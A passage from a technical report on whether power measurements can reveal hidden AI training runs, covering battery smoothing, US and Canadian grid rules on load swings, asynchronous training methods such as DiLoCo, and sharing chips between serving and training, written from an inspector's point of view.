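| Tesla's site battery | Supplier's figure, fast variations | Up to 30% |
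| Another maker's grid-forming batteries | Manufacturer's estimate | 40% to 60% |

The figures closest to commercial practice are the weakest. Tesla has tested its system on AI training loads of more than 25 MW, while the 5% results come only from simulation. NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* warns that smoothing competes with a site battery's other uses, such as keeping a reserve for grid faults and cutting demand at the utility's request, and that few installations have run long enough to set performance benchmarks. If a battery is full or in use for another task, some of the swings may still reach the grid.

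Wear also limits the use of batteries for smoothing. Fortune reported in August 2026 that operators have sometimes had to replace smoothing batteries within months or even weeks. Tesla estimates that a five-minute backup battery lasts about one year if it also does smoothing, while its own two-hour battery lasts 20 years. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because a two-hour battery of the same power has 24 times the capacity, so each cell does 1/24 of the work. The Stanford team's aging model predicts that the team's rack battery will last 10 to 60 years, depending on the job. The model assumes that very shallow cycles do little harm, which has not yet been confirmed by years of use in data centers.

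### Storage built into 800-volt designs

Many racks already contain batteries, but these have usually provided only backup power. Drawing on a January 2026 white paper from the Open Compute Project, an industry standards group, Sandia National Laboratories (2026) expects this to change as racks move from about 48 volts of direct current to 800 volts, or to a pair of 400-volt supplies. Batteries in the rack or in a cabinet beside it could then help manage the draw from the grid during normal operation.

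NVIDIA plans to convert the utility's alternating current to 800-volt direct current once, for the whole facility, and distribute that to the racks. Batteries and capacitors work on direct current too, so operators could connect them at more points along the way. NVIDIA would put capacitors near the racks for swings lasting milliseconds to seconds, and large batteries at the grid connection for changes lasting seconds to minutes.

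A battery can also sit directly in the path of the power, between the computers and the rectifier that converts alternating current to direct current. Wright (2026), in *A new 800VDC Power Architecture*, presented such a design to ERCOT's working group on behalf of the supplier DIMAAG. The operator could in principle hold the rectifier's draw steady and let the battery make up the difference, which would avoid the timing problem that Lyu and colleagues found. Wright says the design will solve training fluctuations, but the slides include no measurements.

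### Which large sites have such storage?

The clearest documented case is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. Tesla, which supplied the batteries, describes it as a cluster of 200,000 GPUs drawing about 250 MW, and says the batteries smooth the AI load and reduce demand when the grid needs it. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* cites the Greater Memphis Chamber for their size, 150 MW, but describes them as backup for outages and periods of high demand. A source told Fortune that xAI's gas turbines had developed cracks and that the batteries helped reduce the strain on them. For the later Colossus II, Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) reports a $375 million battery purchase, though this report is weaker evidence than a document from the owner or supplier.

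Tesla's factory in Texas shows why an inspector has to ask what a battery is for. The factory's 130 MW data center has a battery that can supply 130 MW for two hours, easily enough to smooth a training run, but Tesla lists the battery as backup power. A second battery of nearly the same size is on the grid's side of the utility meter, so it could steady the grid without changing what the meter records.

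Many sites still have no battery. Several power experts cited in Fortune's report said that developers rushing to build were installing too little smoothing equipment. Rack capacitors are probably spreading faster because they come built into NVIDIA's newest systems. An inspector should expect to find capacitors in GB300 or Vera Rubin racks, but would have to check whether the site also has a battery and how the operator runs it.

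## Do grid connection rules require flat power, and could they excuse a cheater?

A large data center needs a utility's consent to connect to the grid, and some utilities now make that consent conditional on limits to how far and how fast the site's power draw may change. An operator hiding a training run could install a battery or turn on a power floor and claim that its connection agreement required it. How convincing that claim would be depends on what the rules require, and as of December 2026 few of them require anything close to flat power.

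### Why do grids object to swings?

A grid stores very little energy, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When demand jumps, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current drops below 60 Hz, the North American standard. Grid operators keep some generating capacity in reserve to correct this, but the reserve takes time to respond. California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), drafted by people from several utilities and from the ISO, which operates most of the state's grid, raises concerns about changes in load that push the frequency more than 0.036 Hz off target. Generators across the western grid may then respond automatically, which wears them out if it happens often.

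Smaller swings can also be dangerous if they repeat at a natural frequency of part of the grid, because they can then build up a much larger oscillation (resonance). Choukse and colleagues explain that below about 1 Hz, generators in one region can oscillate against those in another over the long lines that connect them. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants can oscillate against each other. From about 7 Hz to above 100 Hz, the swings can damage the shaft of a large steam turbine, which joins several heavy turbine stages to a generator. These masses can twist the shaft back and forth until it weakens or breaks.

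The training rhythm usually lies below 3 Hz, so it mainly threatens the connections between generators. Its abrupt rises and falls in power also produce weaker fluctuations at multiples of that frequency (harmonics), some of which can be fast enough to twist shafts. ESIG's *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025), a presentation from an association of grid engineers, describes how to check for this. Engineers simulate the grid with a range of load profiles and compare the twisting force on each shaft with what the machine can withstand over the long term.

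Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, calculated how much resonance could amplify a training job. In their model, a site oscillates with amplitude *A* at the natural frequency of two connected regions. The power flowing between the regions then oscillates with amplitude

*BA* / (2ζ),

where *B* depends on how the generators are divided between the regions, and ζ, the damping ratio, measures how quickly the grid's own oscillations die away. For 100,000 H100 chips, *A* is about 25 MW. With their values of 0.639 for *B* and 0.03 for ζ, the flow between the regions would oscillate by about 265 MW in each direction.

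They used a standard test model of the New England grid, whose two regions oscillate once every 1.67 seconds (0.6 Hz). If training steps took exactly that long, the largest safe cluster would have 66,900 chips at a damping ratio of 0.03 and 222,900 at 0.10. These limits are cautious because the calculation assumes that every chip drops to idle at the same instant. But the 2019 Florida oscillation shows that the danger is real. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, it ran at 0.25 Hz for 18 minutes and measured 50 MW when it reached New England.

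### Limits in time and limits in frequency

Utilities can limit changes in a site's power draw in two ways. A limit in time sets ramp rates and how far the draw may move at once before those rates apply (the permitted range). A limit in frequency caps the oscillation within a given band. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a band from 0.1 to 20 Hz that may hold no more than 20% of the fluctuations' total energy. Their own H100 job would fail this test without smoothing, because most of its fluctuations fell within that band.

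A ramp limit may do nothing to reduce the rapid power swings of training, depending on how the utility measures ramps. California ISO proposes a maximum of 20 MW per minute, averaged over a rolling ten minutes, so an instant change of 28 MW counts as 2.8 MW per minute. A site could swing by nearly 200 MW every second and still comply, and a training run drawing that much power could crash without exceeding the limit. California ISO recognizes that it needs a separate limit for fast cycling but has left the value "to be determined".

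### Which rules are binding in December 2026?

No nationwide US standard in force limits power swings at data centers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them before they become binding. So far, NERC has issued only advice on large computing loads.

NERC sent utilities a first alert in September 2025 and a stronger one, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on May 4. Utilities and grid operators had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC will not penalize them for ignoring the recommended actions. In the second alert, NERC asks them to collect each site's expected ramp rates but does not set a maximum.

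NERC has come closest to recommending power smoothing in *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the same month. It urges grid planners to set numerical limits on the size and frequency of oscillations from large loads. It says owners of AI training sites should then meet those limits, as their grid operators direct, by means "including software mitigations, GPU power smoothing, and rack-level energy storage." Henry's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* notes that the guideline is voluntary.

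On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards, as Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. The drafts had passed their final ballot by mid-October, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, expected approval in the first quarter of 2027.

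Even then, the first standards will probably not require smoothing. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarizes the August drafts, in which the drafting team concentrated on procedures and left out technical details that are still changing or that vary by region. NERC and FERC have been more concerned about data centers that abruptly leave the grid after a fault. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Virginia cut their demand by roughly 3.8 gigawatts (about 3 gigawatts according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*) after a fault on a transmission line. Rules on staying connected through such faults are therefore next.

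The new standards would cover computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Brinckman reports that this threshold would cover 86% of the data center load NERC expects by the end of 2027, while a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. A site with 40,000 H100-class chips would draw about 40 MW and fall below both thresholds, so its operator could not cite the standards as a reason for smoothing, though a local utility might have stricter terms.

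The numerical limits that exist come from regional grid operators and individual utilities. California ISO collected many of them in June 2026:

| Body | Status | Limits on the power draw |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern US | Required | 20 MW per minute; less than 10 MW of variation over 4 to 6 seconds; caps in several frequency bands |
| American Transmission Company (ATC), a grid owner in the Midwest | Required; guide dated August 2025 | 30 MW per minute for changes above 50 MW; less than 25 MW of variation over 5 seconds |
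| Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central US | Required | Less than 25 MW of variation over 5 seconds |
| Long Island Power Authority | Required | Less than 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz; less than 3.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz |
| ERCOT, for loads of 75 MW or more | Ramp limit listed as current practice; variation limit proposed | 20 MW per minute; less than 10 MW of variation over 5 seconds |
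| California ISO | Proposed in June 2026, with no size threshold yet | 20 MW per minute, averaged over ten minutes |
| AESO, the grid operator in Alberta, Canada | Final | 10 MW per minute |

ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements*, which lists rules by operator, marks ATC's and AESO's documents as final. ERCOT's 75 MW threshold dates from May 2025, and Texas Senate Bill 6 put it into law the following month. Henry describes another ERCOT rule, NOGRR282, as recently adopted, but it covers staying connected through faults. Ontario's grid operator is still consulting on its requirements for large computing loads.

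FERC also has a larger proceeding on how big loads connect to the grid. Five regional grid operators submitted plans in November 2026, and *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes them as sweeping. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs. These reforms could change when a data center connects and who pays, but they give its operator little reason to flatten a training run's power draw.

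### How flat does a compliant site have to be?

The 50,000-GPU job swings between 35 and 7 MW, a range of 28 MW. ATC's 25 MW limit would require its operator to shrink that swing by only about a tenth, while Southern Company's 10 MW limit would require a cut of nearly two thirds. Even a 10 MW swing would be more than 70 times the typical fluctuation of the same chips working independently, so the operator can comply with either limit and still have a clear rhythm in the job's power draw.

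A fixed limit in megawatts gets harder to meet as sites grow. If a gigawatt of chips behaved the same way, its power draw would swing by 800 MW, and the operator would have to remove almost 99% of that swing to meet a 10 MW limit. So grid rules provide the best excuse for smoothing power at the largest sites, which would also matter most under an agreement to limit training.

An operator can sometimes avoid resonance without flattening its power draw. In the New England model, with a damping ratio of 0.05, lengthening each training step from 1.67 to 2 seconds raises the largest safe cluster from 111,500 to 423,500 chips, counting only the fundamental frequency. Operators can change the step length by changing the amount of data in each step. NERC's guideline mentions a similar rule of thumb, to avoid the natural frequencies that a load could excite from its location. A site that complied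 this way would keep its full power swing, which would help an inspector. Changing the step length would not help a site comply on Long Island, where the same cap applies to the whole band from 0.1 to 5 Hz.

Future limits may be more precise. Gupta and Kekatos (2026), in *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads*, call existing limits sparse and largely inconsistent, and note that the engineering association IEEE is working on a common standard, P4200. They propose deriving limits from a model of the grid. For starts and stops, they calculate which combinations of load size and ramp time keep the grid's frequency within safe bounds. For steady training, they represent the power draw as an average plus a series of harmonics and calculate which combinations the grid can tolerate. Their simplest version gives each harmonic its own allowance, and a job that uses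 up one allowance can use less of the others.

Under such a rule, an operator would reduce the most dangerous frequencies and could leave more of the others. Gupta and Kekatos point out that if smoothing is a linear filter, the smoothed load repeats at the same basic frequency as the original. Their method therefore permits a training rhythm up to a known size. An inspector who knew a site's allowances could calculate how much rhythm a compliant training run might still produce.

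### Can an operator hide behind compliance?

At the grid connection, to a large extent, yes. The weight of a flat profile as evidence depends on the ratio

P(flat | hidden training) / P(flat | no hidden training).

Suppose that 90% of cheating operators flatten their power and only 10% of honest ones do. Cheaters are then nine times as likely as honest operators to have a flat profile, so a flat profile is quite suspicious. If a new rule makes 90% of honest operators flatten their power too, both groups are equally likely to have a flat profile, and it no longer helps tell them apart. This can happen even if the strict rule applies only in some places, because manufacturers will build equipment for the strictest customers and sell it to the others too.

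Connection rules are a weaker excuse for an operator that says its building only serves users, because a serving site has much less to smooth. Its racks may still have come with capacitors, and California ISO intends its limits to cover conventional and cryptocurrency data centers too. But if a serving site has a large battery cycling many megawatts every second, its operator needs a better explanation than the connection rules. An inspector could ask what load the battery is smoothing.

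The rules also let operators choose how to comply. They generally apply to the power that a site takes from the grid, so a battery upstream of the racks can satisfy them. NERC's voluntary guideline lists smoothing on the GPU as one of several options. An operator therefore can't claim that the grid rules forced it to hide the rhythm from a meter next to the chips, or use them to justify refusing such a meter. Running filler work on the chips is still not proof of cheating, because it may be the cheapest way to comply, particularly at a site with no battery.

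Operators of older sites may not have this excuse. California ISO has not decided whether its requirements will apply to existing customers. If an operator adds smoothing to an old building shortly after an agreement on training takes effect, the inspector should ask to see the rule or utility request that led to it.

### What records do the rules create?

An operator applying for a grid connection has to describe its site, often years before an inspector arrives. In its May 2026 alert, NERC asks utilities to find out what each facility will do, with AI training and inference as separate categories, and suggests recording the percentage of each. In Ontario, IESO's draft *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads* would require applicants to state the type of computing, the class of hardware and how the load will grow each year. If an operator told its utility that half of a building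 was for training and later told an inspector that the building was only for inference, the inspector would have good reason to investigate.

NERC's drafts would require operators to keep such a description current. According to Meier, operators would have to report the expected uses or behavior of their computing equipment and update the data at least every 13 months. In the alert, NERC also wants a new review when an owner repurposes a site for a significantly different application, such as turning a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training facility. Grid planners would define exactly what counts as such a change, so it is unclear whether switching from serving to training would qualify.

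The technical models may be more useful than the declaration. Utilities need to know how a site will behave during a disturbance, so they ask for the settings of its backup power system and the controls that affect its load. California ISO would also require the models to represent load management systems and on-site generation. An inspector with an accurate model of a site's smoothing equipment could run typical training and serving power traces through it and compare the results at the grid connection. This would show whether a meter there could tell training from serving. It might also show that the site has far more smoothing than its declared work needs.

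California ISO would also require operators to test their sites before commercial operation to show that their load profiles meet the limits on ramps and variation, and to hand over the recordings on request. If the operator runs a known load during the test, the recording shows how much of that load's rhythm gets through the smoothing. The result could become outdated if the operator later changes the settings, so an inspector might want to repeat the test.

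The rules also call for fast measuring instruments at the grid connection. NERC's draft standards would require recorders with synchronized clocks on the grid side of the main transformer. California ISO would have sites stream readings to the utility in real time from phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current many times a second. Alberta already requires such a stream. NERC suggests in its guideline that fluctuations above 5 Hz may require recording the raw electrical waveform, which implies that phasor data is usually good enough for those near 1 Hz. Southern Company also asks for continuous waveform streaming.

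ATC requires sites to keep at least 90 days of operating data, while California ISO proposes 30 days for the recorders that capture faults. An inspector who asks late may find that the data from early in a long training run is gone. Some recorders may also save fine detail only when a fault triggers them, so they would miss a training run's normal operation.

All these instruments sit on the grid side of any smoothing, which is their main weakness for detecting hidden training. They can check an inspector's own grid-side meter, but they can't replace a meter closer to the chips.

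The rules also don't give a foreign inspector access to the data. Operators submit it to their utilities, and NERC promises to protect the confidential information it collects, so a treaty would have to provide that access. The records would also be less trustworthy if the government were helping to hide the run, because it could pressure the utility that holds them. A site that generates all its own power, with no connection to the public grid, would fall outside NERC's proposed definition and might leave no such records.

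## Can training run without a common rhythm?

Filler kernels and batteries mask the rhythm that the training schedule produces. An operator could instead change the schedule so that the chips no longer pause together, and there are honest reasons to do so. Choukse and colleagues ask designers of training software to explore asynchronous training, staggered scheduling and more overlap between communication and computation, provided that models still learn properly.

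Researchers have tested how well models learn under such schedules but have published very few records of the power used. An inspector therefore has to calculate most of the schedules' effect on meter readings.

### Communicating while computing

Ardestani and colleagues trace the synchronized swings to exposed communication, meaning data exchanges that do not overlap with computation. A chip can reduce the exposed time by sending the gradients for one part of the model while it computes those for the next.

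Suppose the 50,000-GPU job computes for 0.7 seconds of each one-second step and communicates for the other 0.3, and the operator overlaps 0.2 seconds of the communication with computation. Each step now takes 0.8 seconds, so the cadence rises from 1 to 1.25 Hz. The draw still drops from 35 to 7 MW, but only for 0.1 seconds per step.

For a job that swings by *D* and computes for a share *c* of each step, Chaudhary and colleagues calculate the height of the signal at the iteration cadence as

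(2*D*/π) sin(π*c*).

That gives 14.4 MW without the overlap and 6.8 MW with it. A detector that measures only the signal at the cadence would keep 22% of the original signal power. But short dips have strong harmonics. In this example, the signal is 92% as high at twice the cadence as at the cadence, and 80% as high at three times the cadence. A meter that takes ten readings a second can record all three, and a detector that adds them up would keep about 41% of the signal power.

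Overlap also has limits, since most jobs still pause at the end of each step. Chaudhary and colleagues note that some mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few specialized parts of the network, spend more than half of each step communicating. Jobs that train these models have much more communication to overlap with computation.

### Staggering groups of chips

If one group of chips computed while another paused, their power swings would partly cancel. An operator can't arrange this inside an ordinary synchronous job, because each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes. A group that started late would delay all the others.

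Spreading a job over several campuses does not remove the common rhythm either. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a paper on the monitoring systems that utilities use, explains that each campus shows the same step clock. In its model, power spikes during data exchange, whereas power dips in the H100 trace from Choukse and colleagues, but either pattern would repeat at the same rate at every campus.

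Staggering therefore needs groups that can run independently. The square-root rule for independent chips applies to such groups too. If their phases are random, the squares of their fluctuations add up, so *N* equal groups show √*N* times the fluctuation of one group instead of *N* times. Sixteen groups out of step show a quarter of the swing they would show in step. If the operator could divide the 50,000-GPU job into independent groups, the building's swing would shrink as follows:

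| Independent groups | Swing of each group | Typical combined swing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 MW | 28 MW |
| 4 | 7 MW | 14 MW |
| 8 | 3.5 MW | 9.9 MW |
| 16 | 1.75 MW | 7 MW |
| 64 | 0.44 MW | 3.5 MW |

The power swing shrinks only with the square root of the number of groups, so adding groups flattens power slowly. Even 64 groups leave an eighth of the swing, about as much as a 90% power floor on the chips would leave.

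Coordinating when jobs start can smooth their combined power draw more than leaving the timing to chance. If two equal groups have one-second steps and one starts half a second after the other, their fluctuations at 1 Hz cancel, but those at 2 Hz coincide. In *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026) simulated a data center drawing about 15 MW on average, with a scheduler that delayed the start of separate training and fine-tuning jobs by up to four seconds. Random delays cut the mean-square fluctuation between 0.2 and 2 Hz by 67%, and coordinated delays cut it by 74%, which correspond to reductions in amplitude of 43% and 49%. No running job had to slow down or stop. Some of the fluctuation could not cancel because the jobs had different and slightly irregular cycles.

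Jobs that start at random phases may still synchronize. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, studied jobs that share a power cap. When their total draw exceeds the cap, the controls slow the chips that are computing and hardly affect those that are communicating. Quick controls make jobs that compute together drift apart, but a delay of more than half a training step can synchronize them, most easily when the jobs are nearly identical. In simulations with several hundred jobs, a 0-to-1 measure of synchrony averaged 0.03 with short delays and 0.86 with long ones. Le Roux Tardif had no data from a real facility, but the result means that an operator's own power controls could restore a common rhythm that its scheduler had removed.

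### Letting groups train apart

A single large run can also consist of groups that rarely exchange anything. In local SGD, the oldest of these methods, each group has its own copy of the model, trains it on its own data for many steps, and then averages its parameters with those of the other groups. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) refines the merge. If *θ* is the shared model after the last merge and *θₘ* is the copy that group *m* has after *H* more steps, the groups calculate

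Δ = average of (*θ* − *θₘ*).

An outer optimizer then treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared model, using momentum from earlier merges. Every group resumes training from the updated model.

Nothing keeps the groups in time with one another between merges, but they may take a while to drift apart. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model training steps whose rate varies randomly by about 10%. If the variation is independent in each group, the share of the common rhythm that survives after *k* steps is roughly

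exp(−2π²*σ*²*k*),

where *σ* is the variation. At 10%, only 9% of the common rhythm is left after 12 steps. At 1%, 95% of it is left after 24 steps. Ko and Zhu based their 10% on how GPU utilization varies, so the true rate of drift in a large run is uncertain. If steps are very regular and the groups merge often, each merge sets them off together again before they have had time to separate. Plain DiLoCo might then keep most of the rhythm it seems to remove.

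The merge also creates a slower beat, because all the groups stop computing while they exchange their models. If they merge every 24 one-second steps, the 50,000-GPU job's power drops by the full 28 MW about every 24 seconds, which is slow enough for Meta's routine power monitoring to record. Energy storage also smooths this slower swing less. By *EasyRider*'s battery equation, a battery that lets through 1.6% of a swing that repeats every second lets through 36% of one that repeats every 24 seconds. An inspector who searches only the usual band above 0.2 Hz would miss this beat.

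Newer versions of DiLoCo shorten or remove the pause. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and merges them at different steps while training continues, but the groups still have to keep pace with each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces the exact merge with an approximate one. In its most useful form, part of the merge overlaps with computation, and training stops only for a smaller part. On models of up to a billion parameters, its training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it.

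### Never waiting for the other groups

In fully asynchronous training, each group sends its update when it is ready and carries on without waiting. Some updates therefore come from outdated copies of the model. Choukse and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can reduce accuracy and slow learning.

A Google team has largely overcome this problem, at least for fairly small models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the model into 24 fragments of about equal size and merge one of them at every step:

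1. Each group trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program that runs on ordinary processors.
2. When a fragment is due, the program needs an update from only one group. It waits briefly for others, but never so long that it would delay training.
3. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, merges the fragment and sends out the result.
4. Each group inserts the new fragment into its model when it arrives, without having stopped in the meantime.

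The brief wait in the second step matters a lot. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on two generations of Google's chips, where the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest. When the program waited for all eight groups, the model averaged 54.4% on text benchmarks and 37.6% on image benchmarks. When it took whatever was ready, the scores fell to 51.4% and 25.7%. With the brief wait, they recovered to 55.3% and 37.0%, and no group was idle.

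The method also matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters at a time. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text or image) scored 69.8% on text, against 70.1% with ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, adds that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

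Evidence at frontier scale is missing. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the largest of these models. The team used thousands of real chips and simulated the failures of a cluster with millions. The team found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, so it could plausibly work at larger scale, but Douillard does not report a frontier model trained this way. He describes tight synchronization as highly effective for today's best models and presents the new method as one of several that Google is exploring.

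The team did not publish a power trace either, so what follows is inferred from the schedule. With eight groups at the scale of the 50,000-GPU job, the typical swing would be about 9.9 MW. The merges should cause almost no regular swing in power, because they are small, evenly spread over the steps and run in the background. A hardware failure would stop one group, so the building's draw would fall by an eighth instead of collapsing. The software can also assemble a consistent checkpoint from groups that are at different steps, so the whole building may no longer need to pause to save one.

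An operator could easily justify using such a method. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop broken hardware. The method also cut traffic between eight data centers from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. If it works for frontier models, honest developers will adopt it for these reasons alone, so an inspector could not treat its use as a sign of concealment.

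### Reinforcement learning

After learning from text, many models go through reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers can take most of the computation. According to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), turning the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 into a reasoning model used 17 times as much data center energy as tuning it to follow instructions, largely because of the text the model had to generate.

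If the same chips generate the answers and then update the model, they still change phase together. The rhythm is slower and less regular than in ordinary training because answers vary in length, so the amount of work in each step varies too. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports measurements of 32 H100 chips, which drew different amounts of power in the two phases, with some waiting in between.

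Developers can also give the two jobs to separate chips. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports measurements from this setup for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The chips that generated text drew about 600 watts each. Those that updated the model averaged 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for new answers.

These figures imply a weak training signal. Suppose that 8,000 of a site's chips generate text at 600 watts each and 2,000 train at an average of 175 watts each. The text-generating chips draw a fairly steady 4.8 MW in total, and the training chips average about 0.35 MW. If a training chip draws 100 watts while waiting, it must draw about 400 watts when busy, so the training chips' total draw swings by 0.6 MW, or 12% of the site's average. The iteration cadence would appear only during the busy periods.

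Training and text generation don't have to happen in the same building. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes open-source software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, that runs the trainer and the text generators as separate jobs on separate machines. The trainer changes only a small add-on to the model, which can be a few megabytes, and passes it to the generators through shared storage, so they don't need a fast network between them.

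A building that only generates answers for such a run is technically doing inference, and its power draw will show no training rhythm at any meter. The best clue might be that the chips stay close to full power day and night, but this is only weak evidence. An agreement that limits training would have to state whether this kind of generation counts as training, because power measurements can't settle it.

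### What remains for a meter close to the chips?

Apart from text generation, none of these schedules removes the rhythm inside a group. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that share a copy of it still have to work in step. If the 50,000-GPU job were split into eight groups, each would have 6,250 chips and draw 4.4 MW while computing, which is more than a main switchboard at Meta's site can supply. A meter on a switchboard that feeds only one group would record the chips' draw falling by 80% at every step, just as in a synchronous run.

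Detecting training with a meter on the whole building is harder, and how much harder depends on whether the groups have the same cadence. Kimpson and colleagues treat the cadence as fixed for each run but dependent on the model, the batch size, the hardware and how the operator divides the work. If 16 groups had exactly the same cadence but random phases, the spectrum would have one peak, typically a quarter of its original height. If their cadences differed slightly, a long enough record would show 16 peaks, each with a sixteenth of the original height and 1/256 of the original signal power.

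Those peaks would still look different from random fluctuations. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of measured power traces, uses a score called normalized spectral entropy, which is 0 when all the fluctuation is at one frequency and 1 when it is spread evenly across all frequencies. In ten minutes of data at ten readings a second, 16 equally strong and perfectly steady peaks would score about 0.35. Irregular steps and other equipment in the building would raise the score. The collection includes fine-tuning on four H100 chips and serving on one, so we can't tell from it how a building full of loosely connected groups would score.

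Decoupling also reduces the ripple that remains after smoothing. The rack battery in *EasyRider* would leave about 0.6 MW of ripple from the synchronous job. If eight independent groups ran behind such batteries, the typical ripple would be about 0.2 MW, which a building's cooling equipment could easily hide.

An inspector with a meter near each group can use the cadences as evidence. Eight groups that train the same model on the same hardware with equal batches should have nearly equal cadences, even when their phases are unrelated. An operator might declare them as eight small jobs, each below the limit in an agreement. Matching cadences would not prove that the groups belong to one run, since identical fine-tuning jobs for different customers would also match, but the inspector would know which jobs to ask about.

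## How are training and serving mixed on the same hardware?

A company that serves a model to the public needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of those chips are mostly idle at other times. Operators use these chips for training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or bulk jobs, and switch them back to serving when demand rises. This saves money but removes some of the differences between serving sites and training sites.

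### How much capacity is idle?

On one public marketplace for AI inference, the busiest hour of the day has 2.6 times as much traffic as the quietest, according to *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026). A fleet just large enough for that peak would run at 69% of its capacity on average, or 63% with a 10% safety margin. ByteDance's engineers found a similar pattern in 2020. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a peak-to-trough ratio of about 2.2 for a cluster of roughly 4,000 inference GPUs, about 65% of which were in use on average.

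That 65% counts a GPU as in use if it is handling even one request, so much of the compute in those chips can still be idle. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replayed a day of production requests on eight H800 chips and measured an average compute utilization of 18.9%. An operator can therefore lend out a whole idle chip or run a second job alongside the first on a partly busy one.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described the simplest way to share servers between serving and training in an early 2025 overview that Atlas Cloud reposted. All of DeepSeek's servers answer users at the daytime peak, so an inspector who visited then would find only serving. At night, the company moves some of them to research and training.

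### Lending a chip and taking it back

Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GFS*, describe a scheduler for Alibaba's clusters, one of which has more than 10,000 GPUs. High-priority jobs keep their chips until they finish. Spot jobs are cheaper to run, and the scheduler may stop them when it needs their chips. It works in four steps:

1. *Forecast.* A statistical model predicts how many GPUs each part of the company will need for high-priority work. It uses past demand, the hour, the weekday and holidays, and it produces a range instead of a single number.
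2. *Lend.* The scheduler subtracts a cautious estimate of that demand from the cluster's capacity and offers the rest to spot jobs. Every five minutes it revises the offer, downward if it has been evicting too many spot jobs, and upward if evictions are rare and spot jobs have waited for more than an hour.
3. *Checkpoint.* Spot jobs save their progress from time to time, so they can resume later.
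4. *Evict.* When a high-priority job finds no free chips, the scheduler looks for the cheapest spot jobs to stop. It considers how many it would have to stop and how much work each would lose, which is its number of GPUs multiplied by the time since its last checkpoint.

After Alibaba introduced the scheduler, the share of A100 chips assigned to some job rose by 14%, and the share of A800 chips by 23%. Fewer than 10% of spot runs ended in eviction. These figures compare January 2024 with October 2024, so other changes in the cluster may explain part of the gain. The paper also gives October 2024 as the date of a set of records in which about half of all spot runs ended in eviction, which makes the dates confusing. A job can hold a chip without using it much, so the higher assignment rate is not a measure of how much the power draw rose.

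Eviction records show that spot jobs keep running mostly when few other jobs need the chips. The eviction rate reached 94% between 10:00 and 12:00, compared with about 2% in quiet hours. Spot jobs therefore fill in the quiet parts of the daily cycle and raise average utilization.

ByteDance's Aryl system lends whole servers from a serving cluster to a separate training cluster. To return them, it first shrinks training jobs that can continue on fewer chips, then picks servers so that as few jobs as possible have to stop. In a simulation based on 15 days of records from more than 50,000 jobs, lending servers and resizing jobs together raised cluster usage by up to 26.9%. ByteDance's serving chips were weaker than its training chips, and at most 21% of its training jobs accepted any type of GPU. This mismatch is a smaller obstacle now that operators buy the same chips for both purposes. Ardestani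 and colleagues note that Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster can run either training or inference.

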